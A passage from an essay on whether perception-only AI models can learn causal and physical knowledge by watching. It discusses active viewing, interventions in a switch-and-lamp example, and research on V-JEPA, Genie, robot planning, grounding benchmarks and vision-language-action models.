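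Enlarging a region also differs from moving towards it. The size of an object's image is proportional to the object's width divided by its distance from the camera. If a mug is 1 metre away and a window is 5 metres away, a twofold zoom doubles both images. Moving the camera forward by half a metre also doubles the mug's image, but it enlarges the window's by a factor of only 5 / 4.5, or about 1.11. This difference shows that the mug is nearer, and a zoom doesn't produce it. The blind subject who flinched seems to have mistaken a zoom for an approach, which is easy to do when the picture has only 400 points.

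### Choosing a view when nothing can be changed

Cropping provides some of what O'Regan and Noë ask for, since they count shifts of attention as well as movements of the eyes and body. A model that crops could also master the regularities of cropping, for instance by expecting a crop around the handle to show a handle. One could test this by returning a crop of a lamp instead and seeing whether the model notices. Shi and colleagues found that models claimed to check a picture again without noticing that it had been swapped, which suggests that many would miss the lamp. But cropping a still photograph can't produce most of the regularities that O'Regan and Noë consider typical of vision, such as hidden parts coming into view.

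A model that could steer a live camera around the table would meet nearly all of O'Regan and Noë's requirements for vision. It would no longer be perception-only, because it could change its own position, but it still couldn't touch anything. The woman with the phone can supply part of this ability by moving the camera at the model's request. O'Regan and Noë would want the model to anticipate what the movement will show. A model that requested a view from the left because the handle should appear there, and revised its judgment when it didn't, would be testing an expectation much as a person does.

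Active inference also counts looking as a kind of action. According to the book *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, someone reading a page is already engaged in it, because she moves her eyes to resolve uncertainty about what the words are. One can measure how much a view resolves. Suppose a camera directly above the mug leaves an even chance that the base overhangs, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. A view from the side would settle the question correctly 95% of the time whichever answer is true. The uncertainty that remains is

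−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

so the side view is worth about 0.71 bits. A crop of the overhead picture is worth nothing if the overhang can't be seen from above. A model that asked for the side view instead of another crop would be choosing the more informative observation, and the answer could prove it wrong.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how acting can also help a system identify itself. They imagine a person whose only sensory input is video from dozens of security cameras, and who has to work out which of the people on the screens is her. Knowing her own hair colour would help, but waving a hand would be a far better test. A model that asks for the phone to move left and then sees the whole scene shift right could similarly learn that this is the camera that responds to its requests. It would need someone to move the phone, and it would normally lose what it had learned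 when the conversation ended.

Choosing views doesn't supply everything that Pezzulo and colleagues want. They describe living things as also changing their surroundings to meet their needs, and learning from how the world responds. A model that only looks has no needs to meet, which was already the main difficulty in crediting it with beliefs. It can test predictions about where things are and how they look from elsewhere, but to find out what would happen if something in the scene changed, it has to wait for the change or rely on what it learned in training. A camera that circled the table could show exactly how far the mug's base sticks out over the edge. But if somebody had glued the mug down, the model could look for hours and still predict that it would fall if knocked, while the woman could find out by pushing it.

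## What do models learn by watching, and what does training on action add?

A simpler case, with only a switch and a lamp, makes it easier to see what the woman learns by pushing the glued mug and when a model could learn the same thing by watching.

### A switch, a lamp and a timer

Suppose a room has a switch and a lamp. In world A, the switch controls the lamp. In world B, the switch isn't wired to anything, and a hidden timer turns both on and off together. In both worlds, the switch and the lamp are each on half the time, and their states always match.

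| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing both on | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of seeing both off | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of seeing one on and the other off | 0 | 0 |
| Chance that the lamp is on after somebody sets the switch to on | 1 | 0.5 |

The first three rows cover everything a camera could record while nobody touches the room, and they are identical. The last row describes an intervention. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes it with a "do", to separate setting the switch from seeing it in that position:

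P(lamp on | switch on) = 1 in both worlds
P(lamp on | do(switch on)) = 1 in A and 0.5 in B

In world B, moving the switch by hand doesn't affect the timer, which has the lamp on half the time. The 0.5 holds if the person picks a moment at random and sets the switch to on, whatever its position was. She would learn more by waiting until the switch and lamp are both off and then turning the switch on, because the lamp would light in A and stay dark in B.

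Suppose a watcher starts by thinking the two worlds equally likely. After a year of video of the untouched room, the odds are still 1 to 1, because the video was equally probable in both worlds. If somebody then sets the switch to on at a random moment and the lamp is lit, the odds become 2 to 1 in favour of A. If the lamp is lit in ten such trials, spaced far enough apart for the timer to change unpredictably in between, the odds become about 1,000 to 1. If it is dark in any trial, the watcher can rule out A.

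A larger network wouldn't help, because the video doesn't contain the information. A model trained on text about houses would predict world A and would usually be right, since most switches do control something. But that prediction comes from its text prior, and it would be the same in world B.

### When somebody else does the pushing

Watching can close the gap if the video shows somebody else intervening. Suppose a man in the video flips the switch whenever he feels like it. A model watching him gets the same evidence as he does. Anything that moves the switch independently of the timer would distinguish the two worlds, even a cat stepping on the switch.

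The watcher does need some reason to think that the movement was independent of anything else that could have caused the outcome. If the man flips the switch when his phone rings, and the timer also makes the phone ring, the timer could be causing both the flip and the light, and the video again can't show whether the switch controls the lamp. People in videos rarely act at random. They reach for a mug when it starts to wobble, for example, so in a large collection of home videos a reaching hand might often come just before a fall. A model that learned only which events follow which could conclude that reaching for mugs knocks them over, a mistake that somebody who has reached for mugs at all sorts of moments wouldn't make.

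The order of events only partly reveals what causes what. If the lamp always lights a tenth of a second after the switch moves, the lamp presumably isn't moving the switch. But the switch may not be lighting the lamp either, because a timer that moves the switch and then lights the lamp a tenth of a second later would produce the same video.

The passive-AI objection, that a system which can't intervene can't learn how things work, is therefore too strong as a general claim. The internet holds an enormous number of recordings of people and animals pushing things, and experiments are needed to determine how much models learn from them.

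### Physics from video

Psychologists test what babies expect by showing them something impossible and measuring how long they look. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied a version of this test to V-JEPA, a network from Meta that learns only by watching. V-JEPA is trained to fill in large hidden blocks of a video. It predicts the vectors an encoder would give for those blocks rather than their pixels, so it can leave out unpredictable details.

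After training, the researchers showed the network pairs of videos that differed in one event. In one video of a pair, for example, a ball might roll behind a screen and never come out. As the video played, they measured

surprise = distance between the vectors the network predicted and the vectors of the frames that followed

and counted the network as right if the impossible video surprised it more. Guessing would give 50%. V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, 66% on a second set and 62% on a third. For each network and each physical principle, the researchers used the length of past video that gave the best result, which flatters every score a little. Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are vision-language models, did only slightly better than untrained networks. Their task was different, however. They produce only text, so the researchers asked them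 which of the two videos was impossible.

A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of tutorial videos still chose correctly over 70% of the time for every principle tested. A child awake twelve hours a day takes in that much in about eleven days, but the model went through its 128 hours about 2,000 times, the equivalent of 30 years of video.

The kind of video mattered a great deal. The network performed close to chance when trained only on short clips of specific motions, such as throwing or uncovering something. There were about 200,000 clips, each a few seconds long, so too little footage probably isn't the reason. This is some evidence against the idea that watching people act on objects is enough, since the clips show people doing that.

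The network was good at detecting when objects vanished or lost their support. It scored 98.1% on violations of support, the principle most relevant to a mug on the edge of a table, against 58.4% for untrained networks. It did not significantly outperform untrained networks on collisions or on solid objects passing through one another. Garrido and colleagues suggest this may be because such interactions are rare in the training videos, because the network processes only three or four seconds at a time, or because it can't take actions into account and so "predicts the future only as an observer". They also suggest that a system may have to interact with objects to learn how objects interact, but their experiments don't test this.

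The 98% score hasn't carried over to harder scenes. *IntPhys 2* (2025) introduced a more realistic test with shadows, clutter and moving cameras. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) gave this test to four networks in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*. They had trained one of the networks on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from cameras that three children wore on their heads between the ages of 6 and 32 months.

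| Network | Video it learned from | Accuracy on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Children's head cameras, 472 hours | 0.50 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Mostly internet video, 1.73 million hours | 0.52 |
| VideoMAE, which predicts pixels | Children's head cameras | 0.53 |
| V-JEPA | Tutorials, 128 hours | 0.54 |
| People | | 0.96 |

V-JEPA 2 trained on over 13,000 times as much video as the network trained on tutorials and did no better. Su and colleagues conclude that visual data may not be enough and propose adding records of the camera wearer's own movements. A head camera captures the changes in view that a child's movements cause, but not the movements themselves. Training on its footage is a small, real version of the recorded-life thought experiment, except that the thought experiment also includes a record of movement.

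This result doesn't show that the networks needed action data, because none of the four had any for comparison. They may have needed a better way of learning from the same video. The babies in the experiment with the partly hidden rod couldn't yet move around either, and 472 hours is only a small part of what a toddler has seen. Su and colleagues also found that the networks' surprise rose and fell in almost the same way for the possible and impossible videos in a pair, so noise could easily determine the answer.

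These experiments are mainly about knowledge, but they also bear on content. The network acquired a state that tracks the ball behind the screen without moving, and this state improves its predictions. Anyone who accepts that Othello-GPT has states about the board therefore has the same reason to accept that this state is about the ball.

### Inferring actions from unlabelled video

Most videos come with no record of what the people in them were trying to do or which buttons they pressed. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) showed in *Genie* that a network can infer something like this record. They trained it on 30,000 hours of video of people playing two-dimensional platform games, with no information about the players' controls.

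One part of the network compares each frame with the next and chooses one of eight codes to describe the change. Another part is trained to reconstruct the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. A choice among eight codes carries only three bits of information, far too little to describe a picture, so training pushes the codes to represent the most important change that the earlier frames don't already reveal. In a platform game, that is usually what the player did. A user can then start from a single picture and play by choosing codes. She isn't told what each code does, but its effect is consistent from one picture to another, so she can learn the codes like the buttons on a new controller.

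The researchers also used these codes to label videos of an expert playing a different game, then trained a second network to choose the code the expert would have chosen. This network needed only 200 examples with the expert's actual controls to turn codes into button presses. It then scored as well as a network trained on the expert's actual controls throughout.

This method would have trouble in the room with the lamp. If the timer ran at irregular intervals, the most important unpredictable change in the video would be the switch and the lamp going on together, and one code would come to stand for that. Choosing that code would produce a picture with both on, in world A and world B alike, and the network would have no code for moving the switch alone. The method works for games because the player's button presses cause most of the unpredictable changes, so the network is in effect watching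 thousands of people intervene.

### Adding a little robot data

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a model on a large amount of video and a small amount of action data. They first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They note that its predictions at this stage do not directly account for the effects of an agent's possible actions. This is also the difference between the first three rows of the lamp table and the last.

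They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, or less than one hour for every 16,000 hours of internet video. Alongside each frame, the predictor received the gripper's position, angle and opening, and how these changed before the next frame. Its task was to predict the vectors of the next frame:

next frame's vectors ≈ P(frames so far, gripper states so far, movements so far)

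To make the arm do something, a user provides a picture of the desired result, such as the gripper holding a cup. The system tries out many possible movements in the predictor and picks the ones that minimise

distance between the predicted vectors and the vectors of the goal picture

The arm makes the first of these movements, the camera takes a new frame, and the system plans again. The researchers tested this on arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data, without rewards or further training. In the examples they show, the arm got within 4 centimetres of its target position, and it could pick up unfamiliar objects and put them down elsewhere. For picking and placing, the system needed pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the goal.

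The predictor learned from recordings of an arm's movements and their results. A person had operated the arm by remote control, so the predictor trained on action data without acting itself. Unlike the lamp video, the recordings included a record of what the arm did, separate from everything else that changed. They also included failed attempts, which matters because operators close a gripper mostly when there is something to grip. From successful attempts alone, a network might learn that closing the gripper always produces a held object.

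V-JEPA 2 did no better than chance at spotting impossible events, yet a system that uses an encoder from the same family can move cups. The tests used encoders of different sizes, but the results still suggest that a model can learn enough to support action without being able to pass a physics test.

The robot system also clearly shows what a perception-only model lacks. Its planner chooses movements that would produce the goal picture if its predictions were true, much as Stalnaker requires of a believer. If it wrongly predicted where the cup was, the arm would go to the wrong place, like the dog at the wrong tree. But it can't use words to state its predictions or reason about them, and a person supplies the goal.

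### Do pictures change what a language model knows?

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares language models' ratings of thousands of words with people's. The scales included how pleasant a thing is, how strongly one experiences it by sight or smell, and how much one uses the hands or feet with it. The models' ratings were closest to people's for features unrelated to the senses, less close for sensory features and furthest apart for bodily actions. Models trained on images as well as text came closer to people on features related to vision than models trained on text alone.

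The pattern is what we might expect if image training helps a model learn how a rose looks but not how to hold it by the stem. But models with image training, such as GPT-4, also differ from earlier text-only models in size and many other ways. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on 3,611 words and found that GPT-4o's ratings were no closer to people's than GPT-4's, although GPT-4o was trained on a wider range of inputs. This is a weak test of image training because GPT-4 can take images too.

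*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a closer comparison, between vision-language models and the text-only models their developers built them from. Its 1,400 multiple-choice questions cover sights, sounds, textures, tastes and smells, and include no pictures. One question is whether a person's elbows are higher or lower than her hips when she stands with her hands behind her back. Across four pairs of models, image training raised accuracy by an average of 2.32 points. The best of all the models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69.04%, while people scored 86.00%.

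Image training may still have taught the models something about how things look. The questions test only what a model can put into words without a picture, and a person who has just learned to see might recognise a burgundy curtain without being able to say how burgundy differs from red. The developers also added pictures only after the models had learned a great deal from text. CLIP, which learned from pictures and captions together, did best of 16 models on another of the researchers' tests, which measured whether a visual word such as "small" lies closer to its synonym than to its opposite. It scored 75.37%, compared with 70.44% for BERT, an older text-only model.

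All of these studies test whether image training gives a model richer knowledge. They don't bear directly on whether the model's states have content, because on a selection-based account, states that are only about captions could improve accuracy more than states that are about colours.

### What one could do in a scene

In *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text*, Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues (2026) looked for knowledge that pictures and text might not supply at all. They had 2,043 people and 18 vision-language models describe 40 unpublished photographs across 15 tasks. Some tasks were about what is in the scene, and others were about what a person could do there, such as where she might sit or how to direct a blind person through it.

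Most of these tasks have no single right answer, so the researchers measured how far a model's description was from people's descriptions, relative to how much people differ among themselves:

score = (model's distance from people − people's distance from one another) / (distance between descriptions of different pictures − people's distance from one another)

A score of 0 means that a model's answer is as close to people's answers as another person's would be, and a score of 1 means that it is as far from them as a person's description of a completely different picture. Models came fairly close to people when naming and describing what was in a scene. When asked what someone could do there, they were about 0.18 further from people than on the other kinds of task. Rewording the instructions helped with some other tasks but not with these, and newer models did no better on these tasks than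 older ones.

The measure gives higher scores to answers that resemble people's, but an unusual answer isn't always a bad one. Models also wrote about 56 words on average, compared with 14 for people. From a second experiment, the researchers concluded that the difference between models and people wasn't only stylistic, and that giving the models explicit spatial information didn't remove it.

The researchers examined caption collections and found that captions rarely say what somebody could do in a scene, such as sit on a low wall, probably because people don't bother to write what everyone can see. A perception-only model may therefore have missed this knowledge because people left it unwritten, not directly because the model lacks a body. A developer could supply some of it by writing it down. The researchers think that no caption or photograph could supply all of it, because it depends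 on moving a body through space. That remains a conjecture, since the models they tested differed in many ways and none of the comparisons isolated experience of movement.

### Agents that move around

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2020), in *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalization in a situated agent*, came closer to isolating what training on action adds. They trained an agent in a simulated room to follow instructions about objects, then tested it on instructions that combined familiar words in new ways. The agent handled these better than a network trained to label still pictures. It also did better when it saw the room from its own moving viewpoint than from a fixed one.

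Like the early trials of the camera for blind people, this comparison can't separate the effect of controlling the views from the effect of having more of them, and the researchers emphasise the variety of what the agent saw. Training a passive network on a recording of everything the agent saw would show how much of the advantage came from control. The second kitten in the carousel provided the same kind of comparison.

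If the benefit came from the variety, a perception-only model could get most of it from video shot by a moving camera. That would support the view that models can gain richer knowledge by watching, but it wouldn't settle the separate argument that the agent's words gained content from the rewards it received for finding the right object.

### Predicting what an action will do

The lamp example suggests that one direct way to test a model's causal knowledge is to describe an action and ask for the result. *ActionEQA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,795 multiple-choice questions about actions and their results, built from recordings of real robots. Some show a scene and an action and ask which of four pictures comes next. Others show the scene before and after and ask which action caused the change. The actions appear as a goal ("Close the microwave"), as directions of movement,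 or as seven numbers giving the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening.

Of the 34 vision-language models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 58.4% overall against 95.6% for people. Guessing would give about 25%. These are its scores, in per cent, on questions from one of the three robot collections, with people's scores in brackets:

| How the question describes the action | Predicting the result | Inferring the action |
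|---|---|---|
| As a goal | 52.7 (95.7) | 70.3 (92.9) |
| As directions of movement | 44.6 (91.2) | 42.5 (95.3) |
| As seven numbers | 48.9 (96.7) | 73.9 (92.6) |

Models were generally better at inferring an action than at predicting its result, partly because they can sometimes infer the action without understanding cause and effect. If the second picture shows a candy bar on a shelf, a model can choose "put the candy bar on the shelf" just by describing that picture. To predict the result, it has to work out how the scene will change.

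The high scores for inferring a movement as seven numbers may be partly misleading. Claude Opus 4 scored 71.9% on these questions but only 28.6% when the same kind of movement was described as directions. Some of the wrong answer choices are the right numbers in the wrong order or with one set to zero, so a model may be able to eliminate them by their format.

People's scores are also easier to interpret than the models'. People have moved their own hands all their lives, but nobody in the study needed to move a robot to answer these questions. A perception-only model could in principle learn to answer them from recordings. The models' scores show only that training up to 2025 hadn't taught these models to do so reliably.

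Older results suggest that some of the difficulty begins before any action. Gao, Pi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?*, tested 11 models in simulated scenes where only one feature changed at a time. All 11 were close to chance at telling objects' paths apart, and they tended to judge blue objects to be moving faster than green ones. A model that links speed with colour has learned an association that a few trials with a blue ball and a green ball would break.

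### Models that output movements

Vision-language-action models go furthest, because they connect what a model has learned from pictures and text to a robot. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) trained vision-language models on web data and robot data together, writing the robot's movements as strings of tokens so that the models could learn to produce them in the same way as words. In situations the robot data didn't cover, the trained models succeeded 62% of the time, against 32% for an earlier model trained mainly on robot data. They could also pick out a rock when asked for an improvised hammer.

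The robot recordings contained nothing about improvised hammers, so the model used what it had learned from text and pictures to decide what to pick up. At least some of what a perception-only model learns can therefore guide movement once the model is connected to a robot. This doesn't show that the model had beliefs beforehand, but it counts against the idea that such knowledge only helps a model produce words.

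Most of these models learn by imitation. The developers collect recordings of people operating robots, and training raises the probability of

the operator's movement, given the scene and the instruction

whereas the predictor in V-JEPA 2 learned

the next scene, given the present scene and the movement

Imitation teaches a model to act, but not necessarily what its actions do. In the room with the lamp, a robot trained on recordings of a man who flips the switch whenever he enters a dark room would learn to flip it too. It would do so as readily in world B as in world A, and its training would never reward it for noticing that the lamp had stayed dark. By itself, imitation supplies the language exit that Sellars and Putnam described, but not the correction by results that makes pushing a mug informative.

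Some developers have begun to add that correction. In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence described π*0.6, a model that learned from recordings of people operating the robot, from its own attempts, and from people taking over when it went wrong. A separate network estimated how well each attempt was going, and further training favoured movements that turned out better than expected. The company used this method to improve the robot's performance at making espresso, assembling boxes and folding laundry.

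Training a robot on the results of its actions bears most strongly on the content of its states. If a state tracks how far a cup overhangs a tray, training could favour that state because of what happened to the cup. This training bears less directly on belief, because the robot's states now guide actions other than speech, but its goals still come from its instructions.

It is also unclear how much such training changes the text a model produces. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that simply attaching a module for producing smooth movements could damage a vision-language model's existing knowledge. Their remedy lets the language model learn from movements written as tokens but stops the movement module's errors from altering it. A robot trained this way could get better at not tipping mugs without getting better at telling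 its owner which mugs are about to fall.

A fair test of what action adds would train two copies of the same vision-language model, one on the results of its own movements through a robot and the other on recordings of exactly the same events. The robot would then be disconnected, so that both copies were perception-only models again, and each would judge whether a mug in a new photograph was likely to fall. If the first copy did better than the second, acting would have added something that watching could not. If they did equally well, it would be much harder to argue that only the first had gained a belief about the mug.
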